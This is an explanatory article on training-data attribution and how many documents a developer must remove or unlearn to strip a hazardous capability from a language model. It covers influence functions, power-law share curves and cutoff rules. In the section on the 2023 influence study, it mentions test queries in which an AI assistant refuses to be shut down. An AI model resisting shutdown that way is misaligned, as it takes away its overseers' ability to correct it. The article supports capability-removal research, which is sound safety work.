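# Concentrated and diffuse training-data influence, and how large a capability forget set must be

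## What is a capability forget set, and how are documents ranked for it?

A capability forget set is a collection of training documents that a developer selects for removal or unlearning, to take one ability away from a language model. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's billions of parameters so that it gives higher probability to the words that come next in each document, and in the process the model learns facts and skills from the documents. If it has learned how to modify a dangerous virus, the developer can try to find the documents it learned this from and retrain it without them.

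The size of the corpus makes it hard to choose a forget set. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts modern pretraining datasets, the general text on which a developer first trains a model, at hundreds of millions of documents or more. If all of them were ranked by their contribution to the hazardous capability, virology papers and laboratory protocols would presumably be at the top. Textbook chapters, news reports and forum threads would follow, each contributing a little less than the one before. The developer has to choose a cutoff somewhere in that list, and the documents above it form the forget set. If the set is too small, the model learns the capability from the documents that remain, and if it is too large, the model loses ordinary biology as well.

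Nobody appears to have published a ranking of training documents for a whole hazardous capability. The methods for producing one come from work on single model outputs, small models and harmless stand-in tasks.

### The influence of one document

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training document changed a model's behaviour. It rests on a counterfactual: train the model again with everything the same except that one document is missing, and see what changes. For that one needs a measure of behaviour, usually the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, write the exact quantity, the leave-one-out effect, as a difference between two training runs. For a document z in a corpus S and a measure f, it is

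f(model trained on S) − f(model trained on S without z).

An influence score is an estimate of this quantity: the estimated change in the chosen measure from adding or removing one document.

Computing the leave-one-out effect exactly takes one extra training run per document. A corpus of 500 million documents would need 500 million pretraining runs, and a single run already cost millions of dollars in 2023. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on identical data differ a little due to random initialisation and data order. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to this randomness. For one document among hundreds of millions, the noise may well be larger than the effect.

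Influence functions offer a way around the retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the trained parameters and L(z, θ) for the model's loss on document z, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly.

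The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ), has one entry per parameter and gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole corpus, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The rest of the corpus constrains the parameters more in directions of high curvature, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian makes the shift due to z smaller in those directions and larger where the curvature is low. The query gradient, ∇f(θ), gives the direction that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. Its dot product with the shift is a single number, which is large when the shift makes the answer more likely.

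The derivation gives document z a small extra weight in the training loss and calculates how the best parameters change as that weight moves away from zero. With N documents in the corpus, a weight of 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of z, and a weight of −1/N to deleting it. Because the formula is a straight-line approximation, it predicts equal and opposite effects for the two. On the scale Grosse and colleagues report, a score of 1 means one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

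The straight-line approximation holds only if training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers of large models stop well before that. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues instead use a related matrix, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, which always has one. As a result, their scores describe only what would happen close to the model's final parameters, and may miss larger reorganisations that a full retraining would bring.

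### Cheaper estimates

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with 52 billion rows and as many columns, so nobody inverts it directly. Researchers have developed a family of approximations and alternatives:

- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and scores a document by how closely its gradient lines up with the query gradient. TracIn, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines it, adds up such products over several checkpoints from the training run, weighting each by the learning rate.
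- EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues, treats the layers of the network as independent and approximates the curvature of each one with much smaller matrices that are cheap to invert.
- TRAK and TrackStar compress the gradients and estimate the curvature in that smaller space.
- LoRIF compresses them further, by storing each one as a low-rank factorisation, and takes gradient-based attribution to 70 billion parameters, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026).
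- MAGIC uses no Hessian and differentiates the measure back through every step of the actual training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, put the cost at roughly that of training the model once more for each question.
- STRIDE learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate training on random subsets of the data, and then solves for the contribution of each document.
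- BM25, a keyword-search formula, ignores the model and ranks documents by the words they share with the question. It serves as a baseline, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that it beats influence functions in some test set-ups and trails them in others.

Even with an approximate Hessian, ranking documents requires computing their gradients. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. They reduced the computation by processing dozens of questions together, so that they could reuse each document gradient for all of them, and by scanning a sample of at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Sindlinger and colleagues sampled five million sentences. Existing rankings therefore cover only samples, and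 they rank passages or sentences more often than whole documents. A developer who wanted to remove documents would have to scan far more text and then add up the scores of the passages in each document.

Every one of these methods yields an estimate that only retraining can confirm. That goes even for MAGIC's exact derivatives, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) stresses.

### From one answer to a capability

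The formula requires a single measure f, but a capability shows up in many different answers, so researchers use a set of test questions as a proxy for it. For biological weapons, they usually use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as O'Brien and colleagues do. Subject experts wrote its questions to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapons effort would need.

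Each document has a separate score for each question. Chen and colleagues arrange the scores in an influence matrix with one row per question and one column per document. To get a single ranking, the developer must combine the scores in each column into one number, and there is more than one way to do this.

Adding or averaging a document's scores across questions takes the least computation. Differentiation is linear, so one can add up the query gradients first and run the compute-intensive step once. Chen and colleagues use this property to recover combined scores for many questions from a single pass back through training. The alternative is to rank each document by its highest score on any one question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes the same choice for a related problem, matching pretraining documents to benchmark questions by text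 similarity instead of influence. Averaging favoured documents with some relevance to many questions, while taking the maximum favoured those very close to a single question. The study ultimately used the maximum.

The choice between averaging and taking the maximum could matter a good deal for a forget set. Suppose one obscure report is the only source in the corpus for one dangerous step. Averaging may rank it below a general microbiology textbook that helps slightly with every question. Taking the maximum should rank it near the top, but the developer has to compute every row of the matrix separately. Pooling can also change how concentrated the influence looks.

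### Positive and negative scores

A document with a positive score made the answer more likely, so removing it should make the answer less likely. A document with a negative score made the answer less likely, perhaps because it states something incompatible or moves the same parameters in a different direction, and removing it should strengthen the capability. A forget set is therefore made up of the documents with the highest positive scores.

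Whether the most influential documents have the highest or lowest scores depends on the software. Some tools measure the loss on the question, which falls as the log-probability rises. In the implementation of MAGIC behind *Small edits, large models* (2026), the most negative scores mark the most influential documents. A developer who sorted that output in the wrong direction would delete the documents that were weakening the capability.

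Influence mass is the sum of the positive scores over a set of documents. For example, the top thousand documents might hold 40% of the total. Grosse and colleagues use this kind of sum and call it "a very crude measure". If a large part of the corpus makes the answer slightly more or less likely, more or less at random, these effects mostly cancel in the real model. The sum discards the negative scores but still counts the positive ones, so it makes influence look more spread out than it is.

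Summing the scores has two further problems. First, it assumes that the effect of removing a group of documents equals the sum of the individual effects. Dagli and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it fails when two documents contain the same protocol. Removing either one changes little, since the model can still learn the protocol from the other, while removing both may change a lot. Second, rescaling gradients changes the units of the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues scale gradients to equal length so that a few outliers do not dominate the ranking, which turns each score into a cosine similarity. That may improve the ranking, but a sum of cosines no longer estimates a change in log-probability, and a mass computed from these scores need not match one computed from unscaled scores.

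### Two uses of a forget set

A developer can use the selected documents before or after training. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the training data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They chose the documents with a keyword list and a text classifier instead of influence scores, but filtering by either method keeps the forget set out of the training data.

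The other use of a forget set is to supply examples to an unlearning method, a procedure that alters the parameters of an already trained model. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes the general approach, which combines a forgetting loss with a retention loss. In the simplest version, the forgetting loss lowers the probability of the text in the forget set. The retention loss protects performance on a retain set, the data whose effect on the model the developer wants to keep. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), for example, the forget set is a corpus of cybersecurity text associated with the WMDP benchmark, and the retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

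Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field conflates two goals. "Untraining" aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the listed documents. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, aims for the model that would have resulted if every document showing the behaviour had been left out, listed or not. In their toy example, a dataset of shapes, the forget set contains a star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies those circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain.

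Leaving documents out before training is untraining by construction, and it removes the capability only if the forget set covers nearly everything the model could have learned it from. An unlearning method can in principle work from a sample, provided that its effect generalises to the rest, and the examples need not come from the model's own training data. The forget corpus for WMDP-Bio holds 24,453 documents, far fewer than a pretraining corpus. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how large the sample has to be. They also doubt that every capability has a natural set of documents behind it. Their example is edge detection in images, which may arise from many different training examples with no obvious subset to remove. The same may be partly true of a hazardous skill that relies heavily on general chemistry or general reasoning.

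### Where to cut, with ten documents

There are three common rules for deciding where to cut a ranked list. A top-k cutoff takes the k highest-ranked documents. A cumulative-mass cutoff takes documents from the top until they account for a chosen share of the influence mass, such as 80%. A knee-point cutoff stops where the share curve bends from steep to flat. This curve plots the share of influence mass against the fraction of documents taken.

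Documents ranked below the cutoff form the residual set, which stays in the training data. This set differs from the retain set, which represents what the developer wants to keep. For example, a partly relevant article on pathogen handling that ranks just below the cutoff belongs to the residual set, even if nobody wants its effect on the model.

Two invented corpora, each with ten documents whose scores add up to 100, show how much the distribution of scores matters.

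| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 60 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 14 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

A top-k cutoff at k = 2 removes 80% of the influence mass from the concentrated corpus but only 26% from the diffuse one, where the eight documents in the residual set still hold 74%. An 80% cumulative-mass cutoff also removes two documents from the concentrated corpus. It removes eight from the diffuse corpus, since the first seven hold only 77% of the mass, leaving only two to train on. A knee-point rule cuts the concentrated corpus after the second document, where the scores drop from 20 to 5. The diffuse scores decline gradually from 14 to 7, so there is no knee to set the cutoff.

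A small fraction of a real corpus is still a large number of documents, unlike in a ten-document example. If 1% of a corpus of 500 million documents held nearly all the influence mass, the influence would count as highly concentrated, but the forget set would contain five million documents.

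## How does the shape of the influence distribution set the size of the forget set?

In the ten-document example, an 80% target took two documents from one corpus and eight from the other. For a corpus of millions, the share curve L(p) can be used to find how many documents a target takes. L(p) is the fraction of all influence mass held by the top fraction p of ranked documents. It starts at 0, ends at 1, and never gets steeper, because no document adds more than the one ranked above it. To capture a share m of the mass, a developer finds the p at which L(p) = m.

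Most of what follows is arithmetic on idealised curves. It uses two measured figures, both from influence estimates for single outputs of one model. The results therefore show how the cutoff rules behave, but they don't estimate the size of the forget set for any real hazard.

### From a tail exponent to a share curve

If every document had the same score, the top 10% of documents would hold 10% of the mass, and the share curve would be the diagonal, L(p) = p.

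Measured influence scores are much more unequal, and their upper end roughly follows a power law. Under a power law, the fraction of documents with a score above x is

P(score above x) = (x/x_min)^(−a),

where x_min is the smallest score and a is the tail exponent. With a = 2, there are a quarter as many documents above a score of 20 as above a score of 10. With a smaller a, high scores thin out more slowly, and the tail is heavier.

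The share curve follows in two steps. The fraction of documents above x is the p of the share curve, so p = (x/x_min)^(−a), which rearranges to x/x_min = p^(−1/a). The mass above x is the integral of score times density from x upwards. Dividing it by the same integral taken from x_min gives (x/x_min)^(1−a). Substituting the first result into the second gives

L(p) = p^b, with b = 1 − 1/a.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for the share of wealth held by the richest part of a population, where a plot of this kind is called a Lorenz curve. When b is close to 1 the curve hugs the diagonal and influence is diffuse. When b is close to 0 the curve shoots up at the left edge and influence is concentrated. Turning the formula round gives the size of the forget set directly: capturing a share m takes the fraction

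p = m^(1/b)

of the documents.

The derivation holds only if *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and nearly all the mass in a large enough sample is in the tail. American family names are an example from outside machine learning, with about 75% of the population sharing the most common 1% of names.

Published exponents can be misread because they follow two conventions that differ by one. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the density, which equals a + 1. Grosse and colleagues give the formula for a, but their remarks about which moments are infinite fit only the density exponent. They report a value of 2.1 for one of their questions. A power law over the whole corpus would put 66% of the mass in the top 1% of documents if that value is a + 1, but only 9% if it is a.

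Even a correctly interpreted exponent does not determine the whole curve. Grosse and colleagues fitted theirs to the top 500 of about 5 million sequences, and they do not claim that the other 99.99% follow the same law. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) shows that when a distribution is a power law only above some point, the share is a constant times p^b. That constant depends on the average score of the whole corpus, which can't be calculated from a fit to the tail. A measured share, such as the fraction of mass in the top 1%, is therefore a better starting point.

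### Two worked cases

Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. If a single power law holds throughout, each end of this range determines a value of b. At 12%, b = ln(0.12)/ln(0.01) ≈ 0.46 and a ≈ 1.85. At 52%, b ≈ 0.14 and a ≈ 1.17. The table applies the inverse formula to a corpus of 5 million documents.

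| Share of mass to capture | Equal scores | 12% case | 52% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (2.5 million) | 22% (1.11 million) | 0.8% (38,000) |
| 80% | 80% (4.0 million) | 62% (3.08 million) | 21% (1.04 million) |
| 90% | 90% (4.5 million) | 80% (3.98 million) | 48% (2.38 million) |
| 99% | 99% (4.95 million) | 98% (4.89 million) | 93% (4.66 million) |

Capturing half the mass takes nearly thirty times as many documents in the 12% case as in the 52% case, but capturing 90% takes less than twice as many. In the 52% case, the first 38,000 documents account for half the mass and reaching 90% takes another 2.3 million, so a heavy top does not by itself mean that the remainder can be removed with few documents. At the 90% point, the next document in the ranking scores only about a quarter of the corpus average, so each further 1% of the mass requires removing nearly 4% of the documents.

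The 52% case is almost exactly the 80/20 rule. Taleb and Douady note that if 20% of people own 80% of the land, and the same rule holds within that 20%, and so on, the top 1% own about 53%. Even this distribution, which most people would call very unequal, leaves the last fifth of the influence spread over four-fifths of the documents.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a flatter distribution, in which the top 5% of documents held 20% of the positive influence. By the same formula, the top 28% of documents would hold half of the positive influence, and the top 82% would hold nine-tenths.

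These estimates depend heavily on the power law. If we know only that the top 1% of documents by score hold 52% of the mass, the share of the corpus needed to reach 90% of the mass could be anywhere from 1.7% to 79%. The lower limit applies when the documents just below the top 1% are as strong as those just above, and the upper limit when all documents below the top 1% are equally weak. If the top 1% hold 12%, the limits are 7.5% and 89%. The power-law estimates of 48% and 80%, respectively, lie within these ranges, but a single top-1% figure is compatible with forget sets that differ in size by a factor of more than ten.

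The power law also gives every document a positive score, which is unrealistic. If half the corpus had negative scores and the positive half followed a power law, capturing 90% of the mass would take about 41% of all documents in the 12% case and 27% in the 52% case. These fractions are well below those in the table, but the forget sets would still be enormous.

Sampling adds another error, because samples tend to contain too few of the rare documents with extreme scores. Taleb and Douady simulated this for a = 1.1, where the top 1% truly hold 65.8% of the total. Samples of a thousand gave 40.5% on average, samples of a million 58.1%, and samples of 100 million still only 60.7%. They say the bias shrinks quickly as the exponent moves away from 1 and is weak near 2, so it should matter more for the 52% case than for the 12% case. They also prove that splitting a dataset into parts and averaging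 the top share of each underestimates the top share of the whole, which would affect a developer who ranks a corpus one shard at a time.

So the true share curve may well rise faster than a measured one, and the forget set for a given share may be a smaller fraction of the corpus than the one in the table. It is hard to say how much smaller without scoring more documents.

### Taking the top k

A top-k cutoff is the easiest rule to apply because it needs only the order of the documents. It works even when the scores have no meaningful units, as with cosine similarities. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) averages both the scores and the ranks of each training example over many questions, then selects examples that pass a threshold on both, so that a few questions with very large scores do not decide the outcome. But ranks alone do not show the shape of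 the distribution. The scores 60, 20, 5 and the scores 14, 12, 11 both become 1, 2, 3, so a developer who keeps only the ranks cannot tell what share of the mass k documents hold.

That share varies with the question. With 5 million documents, k = 50,000 captures 12% of the mass in one worked case and 52% in the other.

It also shrinks as the corpus grows. With N documents, the top k hold (k/N)^b of the mass. Suppose the corpus grows from 5 million to 500 million documents by adding more text with the same distribution of scores. The same 50,000 documents then hold 1.4% of the mass in the 12% case and 27% in the 52% case. To keep the original share, k would have to grow in proportion, to 5 million. A developer who settles on a k from a scan of a small sample and then applies it to the full corpus makes this mistake, even though the shape of the curve is the same in both. (If a were below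 1, a fixed handful of documents would keep a lasting share however large the corpus became. Neither worked case is in that range.)

Corpus growth does no harm if the added text is unrelated to the capability. Adding 495 million cooking recipes to a corpus with 50,000 influential virology documents barely changes those documents' share of the influence. Real corpora probably gain both related and unrelated text as they grow. A fixed k makes most sense when the developer has an independent reason to think the number of relevant documents is limited, as with a technique that appears in only a few published papers.

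### Taking a set share of the mass

A cumulative-mass cutoff adapts to both problems. At a target of 80%, it selects 1.04 million documents in the 52% case and 3.08 million in the 12% case. If the corpus grows with the same distribution of scores, the forget set grows with it. The developer also knows what share of the estimated influence remains, which isn't known with a top-k cutoff.

However, the rule can require deleting a very large part of the corpus. Nobody would train a general-purpose model after deleting 62% of its data to remove one skill, because most of those documents would be only faintly related to the skill and would matter for other things. Such a result shows that the influence is diffuse, and the developer will have to accept a lower target or use another method.

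The rule is also sensitive to errors in the weakest scores. Calculating 80% of the mass requires the total, and most of the terms in that total are tiny numbers, where estimation noise is largest relative to the signal. Summing only the positive scores keeps the positive half of the noise. Suppose 50,000 documents in a corpus of 5 million carry all the genuine influence, worth 100 units, and noise adds another 100 positive units spread evenly over the other 4.95 million. The 80% target is then 160 units. The 50,000 influential documents supply 100 of these, and the rule removes about 3 million irrelevant documents to collect the other 60, which makes the forget set about sixty times too large even though the error in each score is modest.

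The curve doesn't show which target to choose either. Removing 80% of the influence mass may not remove 80% of the capability, and only a retraining test can show how the two are related. Which documents to remove is also uncertain. In *MathaMAGICal*, where small models learned arithmetic, the kinds of document at the top stayed the same across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. But rankings of individual text blocks hardly correlated between those runs, and the top 5% overlapped little more than by chance. If rankings are as unstable in large models, a cutoff might select a similar number of documents in two training runs, but mostly different ones.

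### Looking for a knee

Both rules so far require the developer to choose a number, k or m. A knee is appealing because the data seem to determine that number. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) describes a knee as the point where the expected gain no longer justifies going further. It uses "knee" for a curve that rises and flattens, such as a share curve, and "elbow" for one that falls and flattens, such as a plot of the scores in ranked order.

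Search systems already use such cutoffs. *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* (2026) ranks parts of a database by their similarity to a user's question. The similarity curve typically has a steep head of relevant items and a long, flat tail that is mostly noise. The elbow method sets the boundary between them separately for each question instead of using a fixed k. Discarding the tail is reasonable for search, where it is worth little, but in a corpus with diffuse influence the tail may hold most of the total influence.

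The usual way to define a knee on a share curve is to take the point where the curve is furthest above the diagonal, that is, where L(p) − p is largest. For a power law, setting the derivative of p^b − p to zero gives b·p^(b−1) = 1, and so

p = b^(1/(1−b)).

In the 12% case, the knee is at 24% of the documents, which hold 52% of the influence mass. In the 52% case, it is at 10% of the documents, which hold 72%. A developer who removed only the documents up to the knee would leave 48% of the mass in the first case and 28% in the second.

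The slope of the share curve at any rank is the score of the document at that rank divided by the average score. At the knee the slope is 1, so the rule takes every document with an above-average score. This makes the knee seem much less like a natural boundary, since nearly every collection of unequal numbers has some members above the average.

The best-known automatic method is Kneedle, by Satopää and colleagues. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) describes it as fitting a smooth curve to the data, so that small jumps don't count as bends, then rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1. Kneedle next subtracts the diagonal, which turns the bend into a peak, and picks the last peak before an adjustable stopping threshold. A share curve already runs from 0 to 1 on both axes, so apart from the smoothing, Kneedle amounts to finding the maximum of L(p) − p.

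When a curve has several bends, the result also depends on the software's settings. According to the documentation page *Multi-Knee Detection*, kneed, a widely used knee-detection package, returns the first knee by default and the last one in "online" mode. The two modes should agree on an exact share curve, because a curve that only flattens has a single peak above the diagonal, but they may differ on a plot of ranked scores. The page's example resembles such a plot. It sorts 1,000 random numbers, drawn from one smooth distribution, from largest to smallest and looks for knees in the result.

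### Why the knee moves

With equal scores, L(p) − p is zero everywhere, so the curve correctly has no knee. A power law always has a knee on ordinary axes but has none on logarithmic axes, because log L(p) = b·log p is a straight line, and so is the plot of log score against log rank. Whether the same data have a knee therefore depends on the axes, and neither set of axes is the correct one.

The choice of range matters just as much. A power law has the same shape at every scale, so the share curve of only the top tenth of the ranking is again p^b, with its knee at the same fraction of the smaller range. The next table shows this for the two cases on 5 million documents. Its second-to-last row keeps the original documents unchanged and adds 5 million more with scores of zero.

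| What the developer plots | Knee in the 12% case | Knee in the 52% case |
|---|---|---|
| Share curve, all documents | 1.19 million documents, 52% of mass | 514,000 documents, 72% of mass |
| Share curve, top 500,000 only | 119,000 documents, 18% | 51,000 documents, 52% |
| Share curve, top 50,000 only | 12,000 documents, 6% | 5,100 documents, 38% |
| Ranked scores, all documents | 15,000 documents, 7% | 3,700 documents, 36% |
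| Share curve, with 5 million zero scores added | 4.29 million documents, 93% | 1.15 million documents, 81% |
| Either curve on logarithmic axes | none | none |

In the 12% case the forget set ranges from 12,000 to 4.29 million documents, although the influential documents have not changed. The zeros halve the average score, which puts many more documents above average. The ranked-score plot gives a much smaller set than the share curve because its vertical axis is scaled to the single highest score, which makes almost all the other scores look flat. A developer who scans only documents that pass a keyword filter would get a different knee from one who scans the whole corpus, even if the documents they both scan have identical scores.

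Schubert makes the same complaint about knees in cluster analysis, where people choose how many groups, or clusters, to divide data points into, usually by plotting how the remaining error falls as the number of clusters rises. He objects that the two axes measure different things, so an angle between them is meaningless, and that the apparent bend can move when the plot is rescaled or its range extended. In his tests on data with 25 clusters, Kneedle chose 8 when he allowed up to 50 and 10 when he allowed up to 100. On uniformly scattered points, which have no clusters, it found 4 or 5.

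Part of his remedy applies to influence scores. He argues that even random data produce a falling curve, so one should first work out the curve expected without any structure and then look for departures from it. For influence, the expected curve could be a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A bend that remains on those axes is then better evidence of a boundary than one that appears only on ordinary axes, though it could also mean that another smooth distribution fits better. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range and that some very skewed ones do not follow it at all.

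### A few strong documents above a weak background

The knee is a real feature of the data in one kind of distribution. Suppose that 5,000 documents out of 5 million describe a hazardous procedure in detail and together hold 30% of the influence mass. The other 4,995,000 share the remaining 70% equally, each helping slightly with vocabulary, general chemistry or the style of technical writing. A document in the first group then scores more than 400 times as high as one in the second.

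The share curve for this corpus climbs steeply to 30% over the first 0.1% of documents, then continues in a straight line. The knee, the point furthest above the diagonal, is at 5,000 documents, and the bend also appears on logarithmic axes. The knee correctly separates two groups of documents, but the documents ranked below it hold 70% of the influence. Enough irrelevant text can still move the knee. Adding 5 million zero-score documents halves the average score. The background documents then score about 1.4 times the new average, so the rule selects all 5 million original documents.

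Without the added documents, the knee would be in the same position whether the strong group held 10% or 90% of the mass. It marks the boundary between the two groups, but doesn't indicate how much influence the second group has. *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* reports a similar limit for search, where the number of items its elbow returns depends on how densely the corpus fills the region around the bend, not on how many items are needed to answer the question.

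The three rules give very different forget sets here. A knee-point cutoff selects 5,000 documents. A top-k cutoff at 50,000 selects the same 5,000 plus 45,000 from the background, which add less than 1% of the mass. An 80% cumulative-mass cutoff selects 3.57 million documents, because reaching 80% requires five-sevenths of the background as well as the first 5,000.

Which of them is right depends on how much of the background is real influence. If the background is mostly noise, which doesn't cancel when only positive scores are summed, the 5,000 documents are the whole forget set and the cumulative-mass rule destroys the corpus needlessly. If the background is real, a model retrained without the 5,000 documents still learns from the documents that carry most of the influence. The share curve looks the same either way, so a developer has to estimate the real influence below the cutoff by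 other means, which a later section covers.

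## How concentrated is influence on a single model output?

The 12% and 52% figures in the worked cases come from the first large measurement of influence scores in language models, which Grosse and colleagues published in 2023. Before then, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In their results, a small fraction of the training text accounts for a large share of the influence on an answer, yet no handful of sequences seems to be responsible for the answer.

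### What the 2023 study measured

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query pairs a prompt with a completion, and the score of a 512-token training sequence is its estimated effect on the log-probability of the whole completion. Some queries are simple facts, such as "Water is composed of" completed with "hydrogen and oxygen". Others are word problems, code, or role-play in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. Many of the longer completions came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so their scores show which text raises the probability a smaller model assigns to the answer, even if that model would not have written it.

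The researchers' estimation method, EK-FAC, approximates the curvature once per model. It then adjusts each query gradient for curvature using only matrix multiplications, whereas the older method, LiSSA, runs an iterative solver for up to thousands of steps per query. To process many queries together, the researchers compressed each adjusted gradient to a low-rank matrix, which changed the scores very little. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

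They checked the estimates against a local form of retraining, which changes the weight of one sequence while penalising any move away from the final model. EK-FAC estimates agreed with the retraining results about as well as LiSSA estimates did, and much better than plain gradient similarity did. For language models, they ran this check only on five queries at 810 million parameters, and they never retrained a model from scratch.

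"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports two measurements of concentration. The first, on a 52-billion-parameter model, scanned 5 million sequences and fitted several distributions to the top 500 influence scores (the top 0.01%). A power law fitted best for most of the eight queries plotted. The second, on a 22-billion-parameter model, found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total influence, depending on the query.

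### A heavy tail without a dominant handful

Scores above 0.1 are rare, and none of the eight plotted queries has a sequence that scores above 1. Suppose training raised the log-probability of an answer by 20, which takes its probability from about one in 500 million to nearly 1. At 0.1 per sequence, that increase would require 200 sequences, and nearly all sequences score far less. This arithmetic is rough, because a score estimates the effect of one more copy of a sequence at the end of training, and such effects need not add up to everything the model learned. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers they examined came from many training examples collectively.

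A heavy tail is compatible with this because the top 1% of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. If each worked case followed a single power law throughout, the influence mass would divide as follows.

| Sequences, from the top of the ranking | Share in the 12% case | Share in the 52% case |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.2% | 16% |
| First 500 | 1.4% | 27% |
| First 50,000 | 12% | 52% |
| Remaining 4.95 million | 88% | 48% |

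Even in the 52% case, the first ten sequences account for only about a sixth of the influence mass. They matter far more than ten random sequences, but removing them from the training data would leave most of the influence on the answer in place.

Small scores do not rule out memorisation. To test whether their method could detect it, the researchers ran six queries with famous passages. One was the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, where the model had to complete "Happy families are all alike". The top 100 sequences all contained near-identical text, yet the highest score was 0.009, compared with 0.452 for a passage from the Gettysburg Address. The *Anna Karenina* score is probably low because the model has learned the sentence from many copies, so adding or removing one changes very little. The influence is then diffuse across sequences but concentrated in few distinct texts. A developer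 could find all the copies with an ordinary text search, so they would be much easier to deal with than thousands of unrelated documents.

Apart from famous quotes and passages chosen to test memorisation, the researchers found no clear case of an assistant answer copying a whole sentence or following the argument of a whole paragraph. They also never saw one training sequence dominate the influence ranking.

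The top scores were larger in the smallest model. For a query about a bad trade between two modules of an AI system, Grosse and colleagues print an example that scores 0.681 for the 810-million-parameter model and another that scores 0.126 for the 52-billion-parameter model. For a comic answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the scores are 2.57 and 0.096. The small model's top sequences mostly shared unusual words with the answer, such as the band name Nickelback, while the large model's top sequences included political satire and fake news articles. Single sequences may therefore matter less as models grow, but a few printed examples are weak evidence, and the paper gives the 12% to 52% range for only one model size.

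### Which exponent did they report?

The published exponents are 2.1 for a role-play about paperclips, 2.28 for the refusal to be shut down, and 2.57 for the composition of water. The paper's formula and its remarks on infinite moments imply different conventions for these exponents, as discussed in the previous section.

In the printed formula, the fraction of sequences with scores above x is (x/x_min)^(−α), so α would be the tail exponent a. The density of the scores would then fall as x^(−α−1). The nth moment, the average of xⁿ, would be the integral of a function proportional to x^(n−α−1), which is finite only when α is greater than n. An exponent of 2.1 would therefore give a finite variance. But Grosse and colleagues write that the nth moment is infinite when α is less than n + 1, and that the standard deviation is infinite for all three queries. These statements are correct only if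 α is the exponent of the density and the tail exponent is α − 1.

The second reading is probably right, and the slip is most likely in the formula. The researchers apply the moment rule to named queries, so they seem to have had the density in mind. They also require α > 1, which is the condition for a power-law density to have a finite total, while the printed formula would work for any α > 0.

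The density reading gives a much heavier tail. The table shows how many of every 1,000 sequences above a given score in the tail would also exceed ten times that score.

| Query | Published exponent | If it is the tail exponent | If it is the density exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips role-play | 2.1 | 8 | 79 |
| Refusal to be shut down | 2.28 | 5 | 52 |
| Composition of water | 2.57 | 3 | 27 |

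Under the density reading, scores ten times as high are thus ten times as common. Infinite variance also matters in a finite corpus, because the gap between the highest scores and typical ones tends to widen as a developer scans more text.

The other five queries have lighter tails. Grosse and colleagues say their third or fourth moments are typically infinite, which under the density reading means tail exponents of roughly 2 to 4. A pure power law with such an exponent would put only 3% to 10% of the mass in the top 1%, less than the lowest share they measured. This suggests the fitted law does not extend to the rest of the distribution, though the comparison is loose because the measurements come from different models. The sequences below the tail may be more unequal than the fit implies, for example because many score close to zero.

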